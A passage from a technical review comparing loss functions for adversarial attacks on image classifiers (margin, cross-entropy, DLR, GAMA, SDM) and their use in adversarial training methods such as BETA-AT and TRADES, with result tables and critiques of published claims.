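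On each of ten CIFAR-10 networks, one 100-step run of GAMA left robust accuracy 0.9 to 3.1 points lower than APGD with DLR did. GAMA also beat FAB by 0.3 to 1.1 points in about a sixth of the time. These comparisons don't isolate the effect of the fading term, because GAMA also uses probabilities, a different start and its own step schedule.

In an ablation on a TRADES network, Sriramanan and colleagues found that using probabilities instead of logits, gradually reducing the extra term, and adding initial noise each strengthened the 100-step attack. The NeurIPS reviewer interpreted the same ablation as showing that the extra term helped very little.

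### Pushing down every competitor

In a targeted attack, the chosen class has to beat all the others, but the margin loss lowers only the strongest of them. Lin, Lucas and colleagues (2022), in *Constrained Gradient Descent*, show a CIFAR-10 image on which two competing classes took turns in the lead, so the target never won. Their minimal-difference loss includes every class that is ahead of the target t:

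L = Σ_{i≠t} max(z_i − z_t, 0)

The attack minimises this sum. If the target's logit is 2.5 and two other classes have logits of 3 and 2.8, the loss is 0.5 + 0.3 = 0.8, and the gradient acts on both differences at once. The published formula adds 10⁻¹⁵ to each difference to handle ties.

With a budget of 16/255, APGD found 0.6 to 4.5 per cent more targeted adversarial examples on seven CIFAR-10 networks with this loss than with the best of cross-entropy, DLR and the margin loss. The running time was practically the same. The loss has no direct use in untargeted attacks, which succeed when any wrong class scores higher than the true one. For those, Lin and colleagues use the margin loss, clipped just past zero.

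### Cross-entropy first, then the margin

Antoniou and colleagues keep the standard losses and change only when the attack uses them. They divide 100 PGD steps into equal stages, each with its own loss, and start each stage from the image the previous one produced. With 50 cross-entropy steps followed by 50 margin steps, robust accuracy was lower than with either loss alone on all 25 networks they tested. Compared with the better single loss, this schedule lowered robust accuracy by an average of 1.05 points on CIFAR-10, 0.8 on CIFAR-100 and 2.1 on ImageNet.

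They also combined the two losses in other ways on the 15 CIFAR-10 networks. The table gives the average reduction in robust accuracy compared with the better single loss. Every method uses 100 steps in total.

| Method | Reduction in points |
|---|---|
| Weighted sum of both losses, better of two weightings | 0.16 |
| Margin for 50 steps, then cross-entropy for 50 | 0.65 |
| Separate 50-step runs from the original image, either may succeed | 0.77 |
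| Cross-entropy for 50 steps, then margin for 50 | 1.05 |

Nearly three quarters of the gain comes from trying both losses on every image. The rest comes from running the margin loss from the point where cross-entropy stopped. A weighted sum of the two losses achieves little, as does the probability margin on CIFAR-10, which also mixes the two gradients within each step.

Antoniou and colleagues suggest that GAMA and Margin Decomposition may work because they change the loss during the attack, rather than for the reasons their inventors gave. They show that the attack makes a sudden larger move when the loss changes, and they think this widens the search. But switching from the margin loss to DLR barely improved on the margin loss alone, so the two losses must also lead the attack in sufficiently different directions.

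Starting with cross-entropy may help because it lowers the true class's logit while raising those of several wrong classes. The ranking of classes is then more informative when the attack switches to the margin loss and selects a rival class. Gao and colleagues' finding that classes are better ranked on an image PGD has already altered is consistent with this explanation.

The switch can also come too late. In the linear example where cross-entropy failed, its steps gave logits of 2, 1.5 and 1.6. Margin steps from there target class 3, which can only tie with the true class. If the attack had switched before class 3 overtook class 2, the margin steps would have targeted class 2 and succeeded.

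A three-stage version, with DLR after the margin loss, was only slightly stronger on CIFAR-10. Using GAMA's step schedule, it beat GAMA on 11 of the 15 networks and tied on two. Its average lead was 0.13 points, but more than half of the total lead came from one network, where it led by 1.1 points. That network was trained with geometry-aware adversarial training, the method whose apparent robustness shrank when evaluators multiplied the logits by 10. If the network's probabilities are nearly equal, the squared changes in GAMA's extra term are tiny, which would explain why GAMA was weaker there.

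PGD with alternating losses was also stronger than PGD with the probability margin on 28 of Xie and colleagues' 29 newer networks. The median gap between PGD with alternating losses and AutoAttack was 0.2 points on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet and 0.3 on CIFAR-100.

### A cross-entropy start for DLR

In April 2026, Al-Najjar and Jelasity's *Breaking the Trade-off between Performance and Cost with an Improved Untargeted APGD* applied a similar idea to APGD, using cross-entropy in the initialisation phase and DLR in the main loop. The experiment tests DLR, not the raw margin. The table gives robust accuracy (%) after 100 steps at a budget of 8/255, and running times for the CIFAR-100 network.

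| Attack | CIFAR-10, WRN-28-10 | CIFAR-100, WRN-28-10 | TinyImageNet, WRN-28-10 | Seconds, CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 70.28 | 44.06 | 37.43 | 213 |
| DLR | 68.23 | 39.59 | 32.52 | 216 |
| DLR, then cross-entropy | 69.55 | 43.01 | 36.45 | 215 |
| Cross-entropy, then DLR | 67.67 | 39.00 | 31.44 | 215 |
| The same with extra starting steps | 67.44 | 38.94 | 31.40 | 215 |
| Targeted DLR | 67.29 | 38.81 | 31.28 | 1,241 |

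On the CIFAR-100 network, the cross-entropy start closed three quarters of the gap between untargeted and targeted DLR. The targeted attack took almost six times as long.

The raw margin would probably benefit in the same way. When Xie and colleagues tested the same CIFAR-100 network, its accuracy under APGD was 39.60 per cent with DLR and 39.63 per cent with the margin loss. Antoniou and colleagues also found that, on every network, finishing with DLR instead of the margin loss changed the result by less than 0.1 points.

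The gain is surprisingly large for such a short phase. Al-Najjar and Jelasity describe the initialisation as computing the gradient at the starting image, averaged over several evaluations if the network is random. Cross-entropy may therefore determine only the first step, although in APGD that step is as large as twice the budget.

The way APGD stores its best loss could also affect the result. Cross-entropy is always positive, while DLR is negative until the attack succeeds. If the code keeps the initial cross-entropy value when it switches to DLR, no later image counts as an improvement until it fools the network. APGD would then keep halving its step size and returning to the starting image. Al-Najjar and Jelasity say they left the rest of APGD unchanged, so resetting the stored value in a test would help show what the cross-entropy gradient itself contributes.

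The extra starting steps in the table use a negated targeted DLR loss aimed at the tenth-ranked class. Increasing this loss raises the true class's logit relative to that class, which is the opposite of what a targeted attack normally does, so these steps are better understood as a way to choose a different starting point. The attack stops them once the choice of tenth-ranked class has stabilized across the batch.

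### Sequential Difference Maximization

Liu and colleagues designed Sequential Difference Maximization (SDM) to avoid images that have a high cross-entropy but don't fool the network. Its overall goal is the probability margin, which it approaches in five stages. The first stage lowers p_y, so its sign steps are again cross-entropy steps. Each later stage n also pushes down the class with the nth-largest probability, p_(n). While the network still classifies the image correctly, the loss in stage n is

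L_n = (p_k − p_y) / (p_k − p_(n) + ζ)

where ζ = 10⁻¹⁰ prevents division by zero. After a success, the formula changes its denominator so that a higher loss still means a lower p_(n).

Ignoring ζ, the direction of the gradient for n = 3 or more is

∇(p_k − p_y) + w ∇(p_k − p_(n)), with w = (p_y − p_k) / (p_k − p_(n))

The first part is the probability-margin gradient, and the second raises the rival relative to the nth class. In Liu and colleagues' example of a failed attack, the three largest probabilities were 0.30, 0.20 and 0.10. The weight w in stage 3 would be about 1, so the attack would put equal emphasis on raising the rival relative to the true class and to the third class. As the rival approaches the true class, w falls to zero.

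Stage 2 is a special case because the second-largest probability is the rival's. The denominator is then ζ, and in exact arithmetic the stage reduces to the probability margin. But in single precision, terms of about 10¹⁹ must cancel to leave one of about 10¹⁰. If the code follows the printed formula, rounding can erase the rival's part of the gradient and turn stage 2 into more cross-entropy steps.

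The table gives average attack success rates on a ResNet-34 over four defences, with a budget of 8/255 and 500 steps per image.

| Dataset | PGD | C&W | APGD | SDM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 49.3 | 52.5 | 50.1 | 54.3 |
| CIFAR-100 | 72.3 | 75.8 | 73.0 | 77.4 |
| Mini-ImageNet | 74.7 | 77.7 | 75.7 | 80.2 |

SDM leads PGD by about 5 points, but much of this lead comes from cross-entropy being weak on three of the defences. Against C&W, the baseline closest to a margin loss, the lead is 1.5 to 2.6 points. Liu and colleagues did not compare SDM with the probability margin, GAMA or alternating losses, which need less compute, so its advantage over them is unknown.

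Over eight combinations of dataset and defence, SDM's average success rate was 0.25 percentage points lower than AutoAttack's, and SDM used 15 to 20 per cent as much computation. Each SDM step took about 10 per cent longer than a PGD step on CIFAR-10 and 2 to 3 per cent longer on ImageNet.

SDM's advantage depends on the budget. In Liu and colleagues' CIFAR-10 results, APGD was ahead of SDM by 0.1 to 0.4 points at budgets of 16/255 and above, although they write that SDM was strongest at every budget. Their l2 results are hard to interpret. The printed update takes the sign of the gradient and moves every pixel value by 0.2, so each step on a CIFAR image has length 11, while the budget is only 1. Unless the code differs from the formula, the projection then removes most of every step.

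In their ablations, Liu and colleagues varied the number of stages and the steps in each. With 10 steps in total, the average success rate was 3.4 percentage points higher for five stages of two steps than for two stages of five. The paper's text gives this difference as 4.54 points, which doesn't match its table. With 20 or 50 steps, the arrangements they tried differed by less than 0.3 points.

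Even the large difference at 10 steps could come from switching away from cross-entropy earlier rather than from the ratio loss, since the five-stage version uses cross-entropy for two steps and the two-stage version uses it for five. A fairer test would use two cross-entropy steps followed by eight with the plain probability margin.

### The gain compared with more steps or more targets

Changing the loss strengthens a 100-step attack with much less computation than repeating the attack does. On Antoniou and colleagues' 15 CIFAR-10 networks, switching from cross-entropy to the margin loss gained 1.05 points without extra steps. Giving their three-stage attack five random starts instead of one start from the original image used five times the computation and gained 0.10 points. Replacing its fixed step size with GAMA's schedule gained 0.13 points with no extra computation.

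Adding target classes strengthens the attack more than adding restarts. Sriramanan and colleagues ran GAMA either from five random starts or against the five most likely wrong classes. The targeted version reduced robust accuracy by 0.1 to 0.4 points more on all ten networks. But a single untargeted GAMA run came within 0.4 points of an ordinary margin attack that targeted five classes.

Xie and colleagues attacked the same CIFAR-100 network as Al-Najjar and Jelasity, so their results can be compared. With 100 steps, PGD reduced robust accuracy to 39.62 per cent with the margin loss, 39.47 with the probability margin and 39.07 with alternating losses. PMA reduced it to 38.92, within 0.02 points of the best untargeted APGD variant. Targeted APGD lowered this only to 38.81, and AutoAttack, which needs 4,900 steps, to 38.79.

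Different attacks still find slightly different adversarial examples. Adding targeted APGD to PMA lowered robust accuracy by 0.52 points on the CIFAR-10 Mixing network and by 0.05 to 0.23 points on the other nine CIFAR-10 networks. Across all 29 networks, robust accuracy was 0.02 to 0.15 points lower under this pair than under AutoAttack, and the pair took about a quarter of the time. Xie and colleagues then combined PMA with 16 other attacks on the CIFAR-10 networks. Robust accuracy under this combination was 0.99 points lower than under AutoAttack on the Mixing network and at most 0.18 points lower on the others.

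## Does the margin loss make better examples for adversarial training?

Adversarial training teaches a network to classify images that an attack has just altered. Published results don't show that switching the attack from cross-entropy to the margin loss makes networks more robust, although a stronger attack might be expected to supply better training images. *Uncovering the Limits of Adversarial Training against Norm-Bounded Adversarial Examples* (Gowal, Qin and colleagues, 2020) reports the most direct comparison, in which the switch made networks less robust. Attacking every wrong class separately worked about as well as standard adversarial training and stayed more robust late in training, but on CIFAR-10 it needs nine attacks per image instead of one.

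### Two losses in each training step

Each training step has two parts. The inner attack holds the network's weights θ fixed and looks for a perturbation δ, usually with about ten PGD steps. The outer update then holds the altered image fixed and changes the weights to reduce the network's loss on it:

δ* ≈ argmax L_inner(x + δ, y; θ), with δ inside the budget

θ ← θ − (learning rate) · ∇_θ L_outer(x + δ*, y; θ)

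The outer update doesn't differentiate through the attack, so the inner loss affects training only by determining which image the network trains on. The inner and outer losses therefore don't have to match. Mądry and colleagues used cross-entropy for both. TRADES uses an inner attack based on the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence between the network's probabilities for the unaltered and altered images.

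### The case for giving the attacker a different loss

Robey and colleagues argue that the attacker and the defender should use different losses. Gradient methods can't optimize the classification error directly because it jumps between 0 and 1, so standard adversarial training replaces it with cross-entropy for both. Suitably scaled, cross-entropy is an upper bound on the error. This works for the defender, who minimizes it, but the attacker can increase it without causing an error.

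Their alternative is to attack each wrong class separately with the margin loss, as MultiTargeted does, and keep the perturbation with the largest margin. If every maximisation is exact, this finds an adversarial example whenever one exists. Robey and colleagues proved this for any network, whereas Gowal and colleagues' similar theorem for MultiTargeted covers only linear models. But PGD can't ensure exact maximisation on a deep network.

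Training on cross-entropy's worst case can guarantee robustness on an image if the maximisation is exact. Every error has a cross-entropy of at least log 2, so if training brings the maximum within the budget below that, the image has no adversarial example. Robey and colleagues' claim that such training gives no guarantee is therefore too strong in this case. Maximising the margin instead gives the defender a tighter bound, because the cross-entropy at the perturbation with the largest margin can't exceed the maximum cross-entropy. With K classes, the two values can differ by at most log(K − 1), so they are equal when there are two classes.

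*MMA Training* (2018) partially defends cross-entropy by relating it to an image's distance from the decision boundary. If the budget is small enough, cross-entropy training approximately increases a lower bound on this distance. If the budget is too large, training increases an upper bound instead, and the distance may not grow.

### Training against every wrong class

Robey and colleagues call their attack BETA, for "best targeted attack", and the training method BETA-AT. For each image, BETA-AT runs one margin attack per wrong class, keeps the perturbation with the largest margin and updates the weights with cross-entropy on the perturbed image. With ten steps per class, the attack needs 90 gradient computations per CIFAR-10 image, compared with 10 in standard adversarial training.

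BETA works well for testing networks that are already trained. On nine leading CIFAR-10 networks, with 30 steps per class and one start, its results came within 0.03 to 0.17 points of AutoAttack's, and it ran about five times as fast.

They compared training methods on a ResNet-18 with a budget of 8/255. They tested each network at its best checkpoint, chosen on separate validation images, and again at the end of training. The table gives the lowest accuracy, in per cent, under any of their five attacks.

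| Training | Attack gradients per image | Accuracy without attack, best checkpoint | Lowest accuracy, best checkpoint | Lowest accuracy, end of training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard, 10 steps | 10 | 83.71 | 43.64 | 39.45 |
| TRADES, 10 steps | 10 | 81.64 | 43.34 | 40.97 |
| MART, 10 steps | 10 | 78.80 | 44.81 | 41.12 |
| BETA-AT, 5 steps per class | 45 | 87.02 | 41.44 | 41.02 |
| BETA-AT, 10 steps per class | 90 | 85.37 | 44.32 | 44.12 |
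| BETA-AT, 20 steps per class | 180 | 82.11 | 45.27 | 45.25 |

At the best checkpoint, BETA-AT with ten steps per class was 0.7 points more robust than standard training and 0.5 points less robust than MART. It also classified more unaltered images correctly than either method did. With 20 steps per class, it was 0.5 points more robust than MART but used 18 times as many attack gradients. Gaps this small could be partly due to chance. When Gowal, Qin and colleagues trained a larger network ten times with the same settings, its robust accuracy had a standard deviation of 0.23 points.

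The clearer benefit comes late in training. Standard training lost 4.2 points between its best checkpoint and the end, while BETA-AT lost at most 0.4. This decline is called robust overfitting. *Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training* (2025) reports that robust accuracy on test images usually peaks and then falls, while robust error on the training images keeps shrinking. The decline is severe at a budget of 8/255 and much milder at 2/255.

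Robey and colleagues blame robust overfitting on the attacker's use of cross-entropy, but their results don't establish this. The network from standard adversarial training lost accuracy against ordinary PGD, the kind of attack it had trained on, so a change of loss between training and testing can't be the whole explanation. BETA-AT also runs a much more thorough attack on each training image, which might prevent overfitting with any loss. Training against nine targeted cross-entropy attacks per image would help separate the effect of the loss from that of the more thorough attack. Other researchers have reduced robust overfitting with data augmentation or traced it to noisy labels.

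Choosing the best checkpoint avoids most of the loss of robustness without any extra attacks. The case for BETA-AT is therefore strongest when there are no validation images for choosing a checkpoint.

BETA-AT also discards eight of the nine perturbations it computes. Robey and colleagues describe a smoothed version that trains on all nine, each weighted in proportion to exp(μ · margin). When μ is 10, a perturbation with a margin of 0.5 gets about seven times the weight of one with a margin of 0.3. Robey's doctoral thesis, *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2024), devotes a chapter to the same approach.

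### The plain margin loss in the inner attack

Gowal, Qin and colleagues tested the simpler change, in which one ten-step PGD attack per image increases the ordinary margin. They trained wide residual networks on CIFAR-10 with every pairing of three inner losses and two outer losses, those of standard training and TRADES.

They then tested every network in two ways. The weaker test was 40-step PGD with the margin loss. The stronger one combined three attacks: APGD with cross-entropy, APGD with DLR, and MultiTargeted. The table gives robust accuracy in per cent.

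| Outer loss | Inner loss | Margin PGD | Stronger attacks | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Cross-entropy | 53.87 | 50.80 | 3.07 |
| Standard | KL divergence | 50.67 | 48.53 | 2.14 |
| Standard | Margin | 54.72 | 48.79 | 5.93 |
| TRADES | Cross-entropy | 54.19 | 52.76 | 1.43 |
| TRADES | KL divergence | 53.85 | 51.91 | 1.94 |
| TRADES | Margin | 54.47 | 51.28 | 3.19 |

The networks trained with the margin loss look the most robust under margin PGD, but under the stronger attacks they are 2.0 and 1.5 points less robust than the networks trained with cross-entropy. Gowal and colleagues repeated the experiment with 500,000 additional images. With both outer losses, the margin-trained networks were again the most robust under margin PGD and the least robust under the stronger attacks. The largest drop between the two tests was 6.35 points, after standard training with the margin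 loss.

Gowal and colleagues interpret the drop as a sign of gradient masking. The stronger tests include a margin attack on each class, so these networks resist the margin loss only when the attack is fairly short and targets whichever wrong class currently has the highest logit. This could happen if training against one wrong class at a time favors networks in which an attack can't reach that class, even if it can reach another.

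The choice of checkpoint may have made the problem worse. Gowal and colleagues kept the weights with the highest validation accuracy under 40-step PGD. If a network's gradients cause that attack to miss adversarial examples, this procedure will favour the checkpoints where it misses the most.

BETA-AT attacks every class, so it should be less exposed to this failure, but the evidence is mixed. In Robey and colleagues' results, the gap between 40-step PGD and their strongest attack was 2.3 points after standard training, 0.9 after BETA-AT with ten steps per class and 3.9 with twenty. They didn't report AutoAttack results for these networks, which would have been a better check.

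### Testing with the loss used in training

Cross-entropy training can produce the same bias. Geometry-aware adversarial training gives more weight to images that PGD can push across the decision boundary in few steps. Under ordinary 20-step PGD, a network trained this way had 53.76 per cent robust accuracy, compared with 46.73 for standard training. Adding more PGD steps barely reduced its apparent robustness, but when *Evaluating the Robustness of Geometry-Aware Instance-Reweighted Adversarial Training* multiplied the logits by 10 during the attack, its accuracy fell to 43.89 per cent. The same change weakened the attack on the standard network, leaving 52.61 per cent. If each network is judged by its worse result, the geometry-aware network is almost 3 points less robust than the standard one.

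One network's robust accuracy can vary widely between tests, even without a deliberate change to the training loss. *Are Labels Required for Improving Adversarial Robustness?* (2019) reports that its strongest network scored 63.65 per cent under a 20-step sign-gradient attack, 61.10 under untargeted PGD and 56.30 under MultiTargeted. Differences this large exceed most of the gains reported for new training methods.

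A fair comparison of inner losses therefore needs at least one strong attack that none of the networks trained against. *Fundamental Novel Consistency Theory* (2025) uses both margin PGD and AutoAttack to test a training method built on losses with theoretical bounds on the classification error. The method's smallest lead over TRADES was 1.36 points under margin PGD but 0.6 points under AutoAttack, so reporting only margin PGD would have made it look more than twice as large.

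### Training with GAMA

Sriramanan and colleagues used their margin attack, GAMA, to generate training images for TRADES. They chose a ten-step version based on the Frank-Wolfe method, which at each step moves the perturbation part of the way towards a corner of the allowed set. Training iterations alternated between these images and ordinary TRADES images.

Robust accuracy under AutoAttack rose only slightly, from 48.75 to 49.62 per cent on a ResNet-18 and from 53.18 to 53.32 per cent on a wide residual network. Accuracy on unaltered images fell by 0.4 and 1.3 points respectively. Because GAMA also rewards any movement away from the original output, the gains can't be credited to the margin alone. Sriramanan and colleagues suggest that multi-step training is now limited more by the amount of data than by the strength of the attack.

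Their single-step method, Guided Adversarial Training, had a much larger effect. It reached 47.30 per cent accuracy under AutoAttack on a ResNet-18, against 43.72 for the best earlier single-step method in their comparison and 44.57 for multi-step PGD training. But Sriramanan and colleagues replaced the margin loss with cross-entropy in this method, so that the attack and the weight update could share a loss and because they considered cross-entropy better for training. This choice is the opposite of what Robey and colleagues recommend.

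### Stopping at the decision boundary

A clipped margin loss with κ = 0 raises a separate problem, because it produces training images that the network only just misclassifies. *Attacks Which Do Not Kill Training Make Adversarial Learning Stronger* tested nearly the same thing with cross-entropy. Its method, friendly adversarial training, stops PGD a chosen number of steps, τ, after the first misclassification. With τ = 0, PGD stops changing the image as soon as it crosses the boundary, as it does under plain sign steps with κ = 0.

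On a ResNet-18, *Attacks Which Do Not Kill Training Make Adversarial Learning Stronger* found that τ = 0 gave higher accuracy on unaltered images (clean accuracy) than standard training but lower robust accuracy. Allowing one extra step recovered some robustness and slightly reduced clean accuracy. Beyond about two extra steps, robust accuracy levelled off while clean accuracy kept falling. A small positive κ might therefore be a reasonable compromise in training, but the best τ doesn't translate directly into a value of κ, because τ counts steps and κ measures a logit gap.

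Stopping early matters most at the start of training, when PGD fools the network after very few steps. As the network becomes more robust, the attack needs more steps to succeed, and on many images it never does. The hinge has no effect on those images. Friendly adversarial training therefore moves from easy examples to harder ones without a fixed schedule, and it saves computation early in training.

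### What recent training methods use

Cross-entropy and KL divergence remain the usual inner losses. *SORA* (2026), a paper on faster adversarial training, describes the standard multi-step method as PGD with cross-entropy. *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation* (Gonçalves, 2026) likewise describes the inner attack as maximising the training loss. Like TRADES, *MemLoss* generates its examples with KL divergence, but it also reuses examples from earlier passes through the training data.

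One exception came from an AI system. *MLS-Bench* (2026), a benchmark that asks AI agents to devise machine-learning methods, includes an adversarial training method written by GPT-5.4. Its inner attack increases cross-entropy plus a margin term, and its outer loss gives each image the weight

0.35 + 0.65 · max(1 − p_y, σ(m))

where σ(m) = 1/(1 + exp(−m)). GPT-5.4 was the only agent to consider the logit margin explicitly. In the weight, however, the margin may do nothing. The rival is only one of the wrong classes, so 1 − p_y is never smaller than σ(m) when both come from the same image, and the maximum always equals 1 − p_y.
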